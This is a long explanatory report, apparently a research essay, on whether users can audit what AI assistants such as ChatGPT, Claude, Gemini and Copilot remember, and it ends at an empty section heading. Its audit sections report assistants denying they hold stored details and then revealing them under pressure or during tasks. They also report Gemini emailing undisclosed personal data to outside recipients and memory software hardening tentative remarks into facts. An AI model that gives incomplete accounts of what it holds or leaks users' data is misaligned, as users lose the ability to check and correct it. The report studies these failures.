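# How ordinary users can check what an AI assistant remembers and why it acts

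## What does an assistant keep about a person, and what would it mean to audit it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks, such as sending email, filling in forms or buying things. In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature, which let it keep facts about a user from one conversation and use them in the next. Such features are now common. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of memory in commercial assistants, lists seven products that have one, six of which turn it on by default. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, but it also means that an answer or a purchase can depend on a note the user has never read, which may be months old or wrong.

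None of this information has to be stored in the language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces, and chatting with the model does not change them. Each conversation therefore starts blank unless other software supplies information. OpenAI tells developers that every request to its models is "independent and stateless", so for a model to follow the second line of a knock-knock joke, the software must send the first line along with it.

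Memory features extend the same method across conversations. Software stores material about the user, selects some of it, and gives it to the model along with the new question. It has to select because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time.

### The kinds of persistent state

An assistant's persistent state is everything it keeps after a conversation ends that can affect later ones. The most familiar part is the saved memory, a note about the user. A user can ask for one ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), or the assistant can write one on its own. Some are inferred memories, which record conclusions the user never stated, such as a guess that someone who keeps asking about local schools has children.

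An assistant may also keep a synthesised profile alongside the notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced ChatGPT's newer memory system, describes a background process that builds an overall picture of the user from many conversations, without the user having to say "remember". Users see a memory summary, an overview page that the system writes. Assistants also keep past chats, which they can search, as well as uploaded files and custom instructions, in which a user sets out how the assistant should respond. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may draw on all of these, and on connected apps such as Gmail, when it personalises an answer.

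An audit should also cover connected accounts, scheduled tasks and granted permissions, because they outlast the conversation and can let the assistant act while the user is away. A user might not think to check them because they look less like memory. A connected Gmail account, for example, gives the assistant ongoing access to a mailbox. OpenAI lets eligible users set up a task that runs whenever a new message arrives, and it keeps running until they pause it, delete it or disconnect the account. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, connecting a financial account may add a weekly finances update that the user didn't ask for, and the export of personal data currently leaves out scheduled tasks.

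Permissions work similarly. Someone who presses "Always allow" on an approval prompt approves a whole class of future actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* warns that changing that permission later does not disconnect the connected account.

What an assistant remembers also increasingly affects what it does. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* a single memory for Claude's chat and for Cowork, its agent for longer tasks. A passing remark in a chat can now affect a budget or an email that the agent drafts weeks later.

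### The life of one stored item

Suppose a user with a sore throat tells an assistant, "my mother thinks I may be allergic to penicillin", and the assistant saves this as "User is allergic to penicillin". The saved memory leaves out that the claim came from the user's mother and that it was uncertain.

The example is invented, but memory software does rewrite remarks in this way. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, fed tentative remarks to two memory products, and both turned them into flat statements in all ten trials. (Those remarks concerned a colleague's access rights, so the result is about the rewriting and not about medicine.)

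A wrong allergy note can affect a person's treatment. *Widening access to penicillin allergy assessment in the United Kingdom*, a proposal for the National Health Service, reports that 90% of patients with a penicillin allergy label on their records turn out not to be allergic when formally assessed. It links wrong labels to treatment failures and overuse of other antibiotics. But a user cannot safely delete every doubtful note, because some of these allergies are real and dangerous. *User as Code* (2026) illustrates the benefit of keeping them. In its example, a user reports a severe penicillin allergy and logs a prescription for amoxicillin ten months later. The system raises an alert because amoxicillin is a penicillin. This user needs an accurate note that includes any doubt about the allergy.

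The user can most easily catch the mistake when the assistant first writes the item, because the conversation is still in view and they know what they said. A change notification, a message that something stored was added, altered or removed, could show the new sentence right then. The example could not happen on Claude under the default settings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not store health topics unless the user allows it, and after that a notice appears each time it saves one.

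Consolidation, the background process that merges, rewrites or drops stored information, may then change the note. Such changes are often made for good reason. In OpenAI's example, a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a memory that they went. The same process could fold the penicillin note into a general line about the user's health, which would then be two rewrites removed from the original remark. A version history, which lists earlier versions by date and lets the user restore one, would let a person see these changes. *Metaphors for Memory* (Kim, Famelis and Arawjo, 2026), a survey of memory tools, found that such histories are rare and that software able to edit memories by itself usually does so without the user's consent.

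After that, the note may go unused for months, until retrieval, when software selects stored information and gives it to the model. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when something there is likely to improve the answer. Retrieval is quick, and users can't see it happen. At most, they can expect a trace afterwards, such as the list some assistants show under an answer of the memories, chats or files that contributed to it.

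A year later, the user asks about treatment for a throat infection, and because of the note, the assistant steers them away from penicillin. An assistant that can act might also enter "penicillin allergy" on a dentist's registration form. The user can question the answer, but once the form is sent, the error is in the dentist's records, where changing the assistant's memory settings won't correct it. An approval prompt before sending is the user's last chance to catch the error, and it helps only if it shows the allergy entry.

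In principle, a user can remove a remembered item by correcting or deleting it, but the same fact can be stored in several places. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Google tells Gemini users who want to remove something to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app that holds it. Deleting only the entry on the memory page may therefore leave other copies.

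### Readable text and unreadable weights

An assistant may keep information in a form that software cannot turn back into text, although everything so far has assumed otherwise. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates external memory, such as text records and search indexes, from memory inside the model, in its weights or its temporary working states.

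If a developer trained the model further on the user's conversations, the penicillin remark would change a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and no single weight would hold the remark. A person could still question the model but could not go through its contents item by item, and a model that fails to mention penicillin in response to one question might mention it in response to another. Kim and colleagues call later inspection of such memory near-impossible. They also note that a plain list of notes is easier for users to audit but can lose detail and make the assistant perform worse.

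Information is also harder to remove from a model's weights. Jarin and colleagues note that this requires special techniques, known as unlearning or parameter editing. They quote draft guidance in which the UK's data protection regulator warns that correcting or erasing personal data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

The saved memories, files and task lists of today's assistants are explicit stores, so an ordinary user could conceivably audit them. Material in these stores can still pass into the model's weights. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a particular setting is on. Switching the setting off or deleting a saved memory does not by itself reverse training that has already happened.

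### Six questions and four conditions

Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, ask how a person would know what an agent had logged about them, and how they would correct or delete it. Before correcting an entry, a person also has to judge whether it is wrong and what effects it has already had. An ordinary user can therefore audit an assistant if they can answer six questions about its persistent state without technical training or help from the company's engineers.

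| Question | What could help answer it | In the penicillin example |
|---|---|---|
| What does the assistant hold? | A full list of persistent state | "User is allergic to penicillin" |
| Where did it come from? | Provenance | The user's report of their mother's belief, which the assistant reworded |
| When did the assistant record it? | Timestamps | The day of the sore-throat chat |
| What has changed since? | Change notifications, version history | Any later merging or rewording of the note |
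| What did it influence? | Explanations, source lists | The advice on treatment, the dentist's form |
| How can the user put it right? | Correction and deletion controls | Restore "may be", and tell the dentist |

Provenance is the record of where a memory came from and how it was altered, including who said it and in which conversation or document. In *Healthcare professionals’ experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice*, family doctors describe old allergy labels with no indication of who made the decision, when, or on what grounds. They have to prescribe without knowing whether a label reflects a true allergy or a childhood rash. Users are in much the same position when an assistant's note has no provenance.

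Timestamps need care because the assistant may have recorded the allergy last week, even though the supposed reaction happened thirty years ago. Hospital records often lack the date of the reaction. *Impact of beta-lactam allergy labels on bone marrow transplant patients* found no reaction date for 93.9% of 66 penicillin labels. A recent recording date could make an old, uncertain claim look more reliable than it is.

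*StackPlanner* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating AI agents, describes the opposite case. A parent asks whether a child who might be allergic to penicillin can take amoxicillin. The stored record lists the allergy as ruled out but gives no details, and the system confidently answers yes. The paper recommends that critical memories include their source, a timestamp and a confidence level, and that the system ask for clarification when it has little evidence. These additions would help the software, and the parent would also need them to check it.

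An explanation of what influenced an answer or action is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced it. If the dentist's form came from the saved memory but the assistant attributes it to something the user typed that morning, the user will look in the wrong place.

Any of these aids can exist in a product and still be of no use to the person it is for. Four conditions separate a working aid from a decorative one:

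- It is complete. A list that omits the profile or the scheduled tasks lets a user conclude, wrongly, that nothing else is there. OpenAI itself cautions that ChatGPT's memory summary leaves things out.
- It is understandable. A person without technical training can tell what the entry means and what follows from it. "User is allergic to penicillin" is perfectly clear as a sentence, yet it gives no clue that the claim is hearsay.
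- The user notices it in time. A notice about the penicillin note is worth a great deal before the dentist's form goes out and rather little afterwards.
- It leads to a remedy that works. If the user deletes the note but the old chat stays, a later round of consolidation may write the same sentence again.

Failing any one condition spoils the result, and the conditions conflict with each other. A complete list of everything an assistant holds may be too long for anyone to read, and prompt notice of every change means a great many notices. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that asks after each prompt what it may keep, and they expect people either to give up on the agent or to accept everything, as many already do with website cookies. Much of the design problem is deciding which entries deserve a person's attention, as a possible drug allergy plainly does and a preference for short emails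 probably does not.

Engineers and regulators carry out a different kind of audit. Jarin and colleagues invented two people with about 83 personal attributes each, gave those details to five assistants, and then tried many ways of retrieving them, which took around 3,800 conversations and 400 hours. Such a study can show how a product tends to behave, which no single user could do from one account. A regulator can also demand internal documents and logs. Neither kind of audit would show a particular user that a particular note is wrong. Jarin and colleagues knew the right answers only because they had made the people up. The user in the example can check the note because they were there when the remark was made, and they can also ask their mother.

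## What have memory features shown people, and what did users make of them?

Users can check an assistant's note against their own memory of what they said only if the product shows them the note. OpenAI has changed what ChatGPT shows several times since 2024 and has published some of its reasons, so ChatGPT's history is a useful example of what users gained and lost.

### From a list of notes to a profile

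OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. In one of the company's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later proposes a jellyfish in a party hat for her birthday card. A settings page listed the saved memories, and the user could delete individual memories, clear them all or switch memory off. The same announcement introduced temporary chats, which at that time neither used memories nor created them.

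That page showed users the text of the stored notes. The person with the sore throat would have found "User is allergic to penicillin" and could have deleted it. It would have been harder for them to find out where the note came from because, as OpenAI pointed out, memories weren't linked to specific conversations.

In September 2024, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a notification to ChatGPT. For a while, the words "Memory updated" appeared in the chat when ChatGPT had written a note, and users could hover over them to get a link to the full list of its notes.

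In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, as well as the list of saved memories. Free users got a lighter version in June that covered recent conversations. OpenAI called the new material "chat history" and described it as insights that ChatGPT gathers from past chats. These insights came from the first version of dreaming, the background process that builds a picture of the user. People could switch this off, but the list in settings still covered only saved memories. OpenAI suggested that users ask ChatGPT what it remembered.

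In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes uploading a photo of a dog and telling ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The new picture included a large sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. The sign was harmless, but the memory feature also spoiled his test of whether a model could work out the location of a photograph from the picture alone. He had to start again once he realised that his earlier chats revealed the town.

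He complained about a lack of control. He could browse the old notes and delete the unhelpful ones, but the new profile was added to every conversation without him seeing it. He managed to read it by using a prompt, shared by another enthusiast, that told ChatGPT to print everything under four headings word for word. The output contained long paragraphs about his programming interests, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans. It also included statistics such as the average length of his messages and the percentage of recent ones that counted as "good interaction quality".

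A model produced this printout, so it may not match the stored text exactly, and very few people would know to ask for it. Unlike the settings page, it gave the period in which a topic had come up for many entries, and the grounds for a conclusion for some. For instance, the entry on where Willison lives cited repeated mentions in conversations about local elections, restaurants and travel between June and October 2024. If the printout is broadly accurate, ChatGPT already held a rough record of where and when it had learned things, but the product did not show it to the user.

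Reading the profile also reassured Willison a little. He had worried that one silly conversation about a Russian walrus would affect everything afterwards, but the summary had kept such things in proportion. Seeing the text was useful to him even where it contained no errors. He wanted memory confined to a single project, and he records that OpenAI released this in August 2025.

In May 2026, ChatGPT added a source list that works with all its models, launching it alongside a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that users can tap a button at the bottom of a personalised answer to see which saved memories, files or past chats went into it. The list can now also include custom instructions and connected emails, and users can often open an item, correct it or mark it as irrelevant. A user who found a sign for Half Moon Bay in a picture could now look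 under the picture for the old chats that mentioned the town.

OpenAI said at the launch that the list may not show every factor that shaped an answer, and promised to make it more comprehensive. Malcolm Harkins of the security company HiddenLayer called the list "directionally useful but insufficient on its own". VentureBeat worried that businesses that keep their own logs of what an AI system retrieved would now have two accounts of the same answer, which could disagree. Those businesses can at least notice a disagreement by comparing the two accounts, but ordinary users have only the list.

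In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version of dreaming and the memory summary. The 2025 version only supplemented saved memories, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to work without them. The new version is the foundation of the whole memory system. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free accounts within weeks.

This changed what users see when they check their memory. The background process writes memories from their chats, files and connected apps, and users see a memory summary, which gives an overview of those memories. OpenAI presents the summary as a way to pick up the highlights quickly, and advises anyone who wants more detail on some point to chat with the model about it. Users can type a correction into a box, highlight a passage and correct it, or choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT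 bring the subject up less without deleting the source.

OpenAI states on its memory help page that the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", as well as details from sources that the product does not display individually. A user can guess what "less relevant" covers, but can't tell which details the system judged unsuitable or how many there are. For example, an old allergy that nobody has mentioned for a year could easily count as less relevant, even though it would matter if the user asked about antibiotics.

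The summary is easier to read than the list. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years might have hundreds of short notes, and few people would read them all. Most would find it much easier to read a page of prose about their work, hobbies and travel, where an absurd claim would stand out. But OpenAI's summary is easier to read because it shows less of what ChatGPT remembers, so it is reasonable for getting a general idea of what ChatGPT knows but poor for finding one particular sentence.

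Where the option is available, users can still go back to the older list by choosing "Saved memories" in settings. OpenAI says that on some plans the saved-memory controls include search, sorting and a version history. It mentions no version history for the summary, even though the summary keeps changing.

### Why OpenAI moved away from the list

OpenAI says the new system deals with stale notes, wrong notes and the demands of scale. The original software wrote notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". It missed most of what people said in passing. It also didn't update its notes as users' lives changed, so some became irrelevant or false over time.

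OpenAI illustrates the problem with a user who has returned to California from Singapore and asks where to get takeaway food that evening. Working from a stale memory, ChatGPT says it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends a 24-hour McDonald's there. With the updated memory, it suggests restaurants near the user's home. Under the old design, the list of notes stayed accurate only if the user kept it up to date.

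The cost of computing made it harder to offer dreaming to ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, some of whom have several years of conversations. OpenAI says it cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which made it practical to offer them the new system.

These are good reasons, and the new design probably works better for people who never open the settings page. But the reasons are about how well memory improves ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems by testing whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. It reports improvements, with a "substantial lift" on time. Nobody in those tests had to find a mistake in the memory or notice that it had changed, so a system could improve on every measure while becoming harder for its user to check.

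The Singapore example shows how this could happen. After July, dreaming rewrites the note about the planned trip to say that the trip took place. If the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the revised note would be false but look current, whereas a reader could have told from the month that the old note was out of date. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention any notice that tells users about such a revision.

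### How Claude, Gemini and Copilot show memory

Anthropic has gone in the opposite direction with Claude. Claude's older memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, was a single summary of the user's chats that the system rewrote every 24 hours. In 2026 Anthropic moved other users to a list of separate topics, which Claude adds to during conversations. Each topic is a short file that the user can open, edit or delete, and any change applies to every later conversation.

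Anthropic tells users that this list contains everything Claude remembers, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes for its summary. But on paid plans Claude can also search old chats, which may contain things that no topic in the list mentions. Users can see when Claude has done this, because the search appears as a step in the conversation and the answer links to the chats it refers to.

Before memory was split into separate files, a deleted conversation dropped out of the synthesis within a day. Now the topic stays after the conversation is deleted, so a user might find a topic they don't recognise and have no chat left in which to look up its origin.

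Claude's notices cover only sensitive topics such as health. Claude does not save a sensitive item if the phone's app is too old to display the notice. Anthropic describes no similar notice for ordinary topics, so a wrong job title or a misunderstood deadline could go into the list without the user being told. These mistakes are less dangerous than a wrong allergy, but one could be expensive if it ended up in a budget that Cowork was preparing.

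Google added an overview page later. Gemini already had a list of things users had typed in or asked it to remember, such as "I don't own a car", and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete them. What Gemini had learned from conversations was harder to access. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete* mentions complaints on Google's developer forum from people who couldn't find a way to edit or delete individual memories.

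In November 2026, Google began rolling out a page that it also calls Memory summary. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, Keverenge (2026) reports that the page sorts personal details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, and lets the user edit them directly. It also offers a history of changes to the memory, which OpenAI does not mention for its own summary. Google officially limits the page to adult subscribers in the United States who use it in English, but Keverenge opened it in a browser with a free account outside the country. He could not find it in the Gemini phone app, so someone who looked only there could reasonably have concluded that the page did not exist.

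Ellis (2026), a colleague at the same publication, tested the controls in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans to remember two cats, and the entry appeared in English, the only language the page supports. People who chat in another language therefore see a translation on top of any rewording by the system, and some won't be able to read it. Ellis then asked Gemini to remove the cats. A pop-up confirmed the change, and Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still recalled that Ellis had made some change to the memory about them.

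This was one trial with one fact, so it can't show how removal usually works. Ellis also reports that asking Gemini what it remembered, the kind of check OpenAI recommends, gave inconsistent answers that didn't always reveal the extent of its memory. The summary page was a better guide and included material from connected apps that a user might not think to ask about.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, combines saved memories with conclusions from past chats. According to Microsoft, Copilot displays "Memory updated" when it saves a preference. It also merges related memories and updates old ones automatically. Saved memories remain until the user deletes them, whereas Microsoft describes the details drawn from chat history as dynamic.

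Users also have finer control over saved memories than over what Copilot infers from past conversations. They can delete a single saved memory, but Microsoft says that to remove inferences they must either turn off the chat history setting, which deletes all of them, or contact their IT administrator. Someone about whom Copilot has wrongly inferred a coming job change would therefore have to lose the correct inferences too or involve a colleague in IT, and would probably not want to do either. The consumer version of Copilot is more limited in what it collects. Microsoft says that it remembers details such as a name, interests and goals, does not remember demographic or other sensitive data, and lets users edit or delete what it has stored.

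The table below compares what these products show about a memory besides its content. A dash means that the descriptions discussed above mention no such record, though the product may still have one.

| Product | Where a memory came from | When the assistant recorded it | Notice of changes | Sources used in an answer | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | No link to a conversation at launch | – | "Memory updated" (since 2024) | Source list, incomplete | Version history on some plans |
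| ChatGPT, memory summary | – | – | – | Source list, incomplete | – |
| Claude, topics | – | – | When Claude saves a sensitive topic | Links to past chats it refers to | – |
| Gemini, Memory summary | – | – | Pop-up after a user's own edit | – | History of changes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, saved memories | – | – | "Memory updated" when it saves | – | – |

All five let the user read something and change it, but the companies say little about showing when the assistant first recorded an item or which remark it is based on. The profile that Willison printed in 2025 contained hints of both. Gemini's pop-up is the least needed kind of notice because it tells people about a change they have just asked for. A notice is more useful when the assistant changes something by itself.

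### What users thought memory was

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. The participants thought that ChatGPT, unlike a person, never forgot, remembered accurately and in detail, and had no emotions. They also thought that being remembered helped to build a relationship, whether with a machine or a friend. When they learned what ChatGPT actually remembered about them, most were unpleasantly surprised. The researchers call this a negative expectancy violation, which means that something turned out worse than expected.

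Their surprise suggests that having a page to look at was not enough to keep these users informed. The belief that memory is accurate and permanent may be part of the reason, since people who trust a record have little reason to check it. That belief is also mistaken. OpenAI describes saved memories going out of date, and the two products Kwon tested turned tentative remarks into flat statements. Chen and colleagues did not set out to measure how often people check their saved memories, so the link between trusting memory and not looking at it is a plausible guess.

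In an earlier study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked further into how people think memory works. They interviewed 18 people in China about assistants' memory, with ChatGPT as the main example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored information and using it to answer.) The participants were aged 19 to 27, and nearly all were current or former university students. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes and agreed closely on a shared sample of the transcripts.

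Some participants believed that memory lasted only for a single conversation. ChatGPT did work that way before it had a memory feature, so their belief was more outdated than confused. A few of them opened a new chat to give the assistant a clean start, which no longer works if the assistant can still use saved notes there. Zhang and colleagues add that people who expect everything to vanish at the end of a chat may share sensitive details more freely. That seems likely, although the interviews did not test it.

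Others thought that ChatGPT remembered by training on their conversations. They worried that their words would become part of the model and perhaps reach other people. They had confused memory with training, an easy mistake because OpenAI may use the same chats for both. Someone who believes this might delete a saved memory and think they had withdrawn their words from training.

A third group came closer to the truth. One participant, who worked in software engineering, thought the assistant analysed a conversation, picked out what it needed and stored the extracts in a separate "memory". This is a fair description of saved memories, and dreaming does something similar across many conversations at once. Another participant thought the software simply collected earlier text and added it to each new question, which is roughly what happens within a single chat.

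Many participants said they did not know. Technical training did not help much, as one participant who worked in AI research had never used the memory function. Another participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

A memory page has to make sense to all of these people. Someone who believes that chats vanish will not look for it, and someone who believes that memory is training may think that deleting a memory also changes the model. One participant doubted that deleting did anything and suspected that the company's database would keep a copy. This suspicion was reasonable because OpenAI says it may keep a log of a deleted saved memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

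The participants also asked for features that would help users audit an assistant's memory. One wanted to know which memory each update had replaced. Another imagined a warning icon that would show the update and ask for approval. A third complained that ChatGPT showed what it had added to memory but never which memory it had used. Participants felt most strongly about inferred memories. They wanted the assistant to mark what it had inferred, let them delete it and perhaps show how confident it was. One compared being the subject of these inferences to "running naked".

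Companies have since built some of this. ChatGPT's source list partly addresses the complaint that users couldn't tell which memory was used, and Gemini's history of changes partly shows what an update replaced. None of the products in the table is described as marking inferences or giving a level of confidence. Users can also miss features that already exist. One request was for a private window like a browser's incognito mode, which ChatGPT had offered since its first memory test in 2024.

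Zhang and colleagues go further, proposing that new memories stay "pending" until the user approves, edits or rejects them. In the penicillin example, the user could then put "may be" back before the note caused any harm. Like Frazier and Joseph, the researchers warn that people may tire of making so many privacy decisions.

They also describe the demand for more control as an "unequivocal user mandate", which is too strong a claim to base on 18 young, well-educated people. The study does not report how many participants held each view. Some participants were not talking about stored memory. One described ChatGPT continually revising code to fit the first instruction, which could just as well have come from the text of the open conversation. Several participants listed ChatGPT 3.5 among the tools they used, so they may well have been thinking of the early list of notes. The study also appeared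 before the source list and the memory summary were introduced.

Interviews like these are good for finding misunderstandings that a designer would not have thought of. But neither study can show what share of ChatGPT's users believe that memory never forgets, whether older or less educated people see it differently, or whether the features that participants requested would help. Participants could ask for a table of contents or an approval step without having to spend time using it every day, and the one who switched memory on and never opened its settings may be more typical than those with detailed wishes. To find out whether a memory page works, researchers would have to give people one with a known mistake and count how many find the mistake.

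## Does the memory page show everything the assistant holds?

For their FORGETMENOT audit in June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues measured the difference between what an assistant holds about a user and what its memory page shows, which they call a transparency gap. Outsiders can't open a company's database, so the researchers told each assistant a set of facts, then checked which ones appeared on the page and which ones the assistant could still produce.

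### How the audit worked

Each of the audit's two invented people had 83 attributes in 11 categories, from birth date and home address to health, income, hobbies and drug use. A language model generated the details and was instructed to make them plausible but rare, for example by giving a young adult an uncommon chronic illness. Rare details make a better test because an assistant could guess that a user's favourite food is pizza without remembering anything, but if it repeats an invented person's passport number, it must have got the number from the account.

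The researchers then gave each assistant these details over about 13 chats per person. Each chat was about an ordinary task, such as drafting an email or planning expenses, and the details came up in passing, with typos and unfinished sentences. The researchers never asked the assistant to remember anything in these chats.

The team picked nine assistants but could test only five. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study, Mistral allowed too few free messages a day, and Grok's defences against bots blocked the program that typed the messages. That left ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a chatbot that people use mainly for companionship.

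Before the main comparison, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the stored memory, so that an assistant could not look up an old conversation. They read the memory page and asked the assistant, "What do you remember about me?" They also asked about each attribute separately, for example whether it remembered the user's blood type and, if so, what it was. They counted an attribute as stored if any of these methods revealed it.

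### What the pages left out

The counts below are out of 83 and follow from the percentages that Jarin and colleagues report.

| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Attribute questions | Found by any method | Found but not on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 | 34 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 | 5 |
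| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 | 17 |

ChatGPT held at least 67 of the 83 attributes, and its memory page showed 33 of them, so someone who read the whole page would have seen about half of what ChatGPT had kept. In one example, the page omitted the invented user's drug use, but ChatGPT disclosed it when asked.

The memory pages showed 86 of the 203 attributes that the audit found across the five assistants, or 42%. The paper's headline figure, that memory pages reveal around 20% less than the assistants store, is a difference in percentage points, so it doesn't mean that the pages show four-fifths of what is stored. The researchers took the percentage of all 83 attributes that the attribute questions recovered and subtracted the percentage that appeared on the page. For ChatGPT, that is 71.1% minus 39.8%, or 31.3 points, and the average for the five assistants is 21.2 points.

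Subtracting one total from another can also hide a gap. Claude scores zero on the headline measure because its page and the attribute questions each produced 21 attributes, but the two sets were different. Claude held at least 26 attributes, so at least five were missing from the page. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that its list contains everything Claude remembers, although Jarin and colleagues do not say whether their accounts had the new list of topics or the older summary. Of the five assistants, Claude still had the most complete page, partly because it kept the least.

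Copilot's memory page was empty, yet Copilot answered 29 of the attribute questions correctly. An empty page is probably more misleading than a short one, because it appears to show that the assistant remembers nothing, while a few notes might make a user wonder what else it remembers.

In a second experiment, the invented users pasted in text, such as an email, that contained phrases like "remember this", and asked for help with it. Copilot's page, which had been empty, then showed 33 attributes. Copilot seems to have listed attributes when it detected a request to remember them and left out those it had picked up without one.

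The pasted text also made most of the assistants store more. Copilot's total rose from 33 to 54 attributes and Claude's from 26 to 39. Claude kept no identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, after ordinary chats, but kept half of them when the text contained these cues. Someone who pastes in an email for summarising may not notice the word "remember" in it, and would have no reason to check the memory page afterwards.

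### Asking the assistant instead

Asking an assistant a general question about what it remembers, the kind of check OpenAI recommends, worked badly in the audit. Claude mentioned five of the 26 attributes it held. ChatGPT mentioned 26 of its 67, fewer than its memory page showed.

Specific questions revealed more, but the user has to know what to ask. The person with the sore throat could ask ChatGPT about allergies because they remember the conversation. They probably wouldn't think to ask whether ChatGPT had concluded that they were anxious about their health.

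Even a well-chosen question often fails to retrieve a stored detail. ChatGPT gave the correct detail in only 35% of its answers to attribute questions, although those questions recovered 71% of the attributes at least once. A single "I don't have that" is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. Copilot replied that it had not stored an invented user's birth date, then gave the date when researchers used a more manipulative prompt.

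In some of those prompts, the researchers demanded an urgent reply or claimed to have permission. In others, they just set a task that required the stored detail, as ordinary users often do. With the chats deleted, tasks drew out the right detail 24.5% of the time, about as often as direct questions did (23.8%), but the two methods didn't always reveal the same details. With the chats left in place, Copilot disclosed a user's age during a task but never in answer to a direct question. Replika did the same with health information. So a user could ask about allergies, be told that the assistant remembers none, and later find "penicillin allergy" on a form it filled in.

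A separate test with Gemini showed that details missing from a memory page can reach other people. Gemini was the only one of the five assistants that sent emails by itself during the study. It put 59 of the 83 attributes into at least one email to an outside recipient, although none of those details appeared in the conversation that produced the email. They included a home address, a mother's maiden name and medical treatment after a miscarriage. Across all attempts, 31.9% leaked the detail in question. The researchers had kept the chat history and used prompts that could trigger a leak, so this is not the rate for everyday email.

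An assistant may also never use something that is on the page. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that memory pages show what a system stores, not what it uses. In its experiments on LongMemEval, a common test of chat assistants' memory, the software never retrieved 54% of the memories needed for the answers. *MemAudit* (2026) tested five memory systems on invented users and recovered much less information about those users from the top search results than from everything the systems had stored. A user who corrects a note can't assume that the assistant was relying on it, and may have to look elsewhere for the cause of a bad answer.

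### What remained after deletion

The researchers next deleted the stored memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and asked about each attribute again. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the right detail after they deleted only the chats and after they deleted both.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
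|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35% | 27% | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini | 10% | 0% | 21% | 8% |
| Copilot | 25% | 24% | 33% | 2% |
| Claude | 10% | 1% | 19% | 5% |
| Replika | 26% | 13% | 21% | 18% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Gemini and Claude after ordinary chats, but poorly for ChatGPT. After all chats and saved memories were deleted, ChatGPT could still describe an invented user's bowel disease, work visa approval and estrangement from their parents. Replika kept disclosing health problems and self-harm.

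Jarin and colleagues conclude that complete deletion substantially reduces leakage without eliminating it. This is fair on average, but deleting Copilot's memories made almost no difference after ordinary chats and removed nearly everything after the pasted text. The paper does not explain this difference. A deletion may have failed or been slow in one of the accounts, in which case the 24% may not describe Copilot in general.

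The researchers also stress that all five assistants disclosed something after deletion, but Claude's rate after ordinary chats, 0.6%, is too small to mean much. A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each answer contained the right detail. It agreed with human judges 99% of the time, and a 1% error rate could produce Claude's 0.6% by itself. The team also did not report a control account that had never received the details, which would have shown how often an assistant guesses correctly. Guessing could plausibly explain a correct answer about someone's gender or whether they drink alcohol, but it can hardly account for a visa approval and a named disease.

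Google's instructions for Gemini described a way to delete all memories, but the researchers could not find it in their accounts and had to rely on deleting the chats.

A company may keep data that its assistant can no longer use. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that chats seen by human reviewers are kept, disconnected from the user's account, for up to three years after the user deletes them. The audit could not detect such copies because it measured whether the assistant could still produce the information, which matters more to someone worried about the next answer or email. A second test some weeks later would have helped distinguish slow deletion from failed deletion.

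### How much weight the audit can bear

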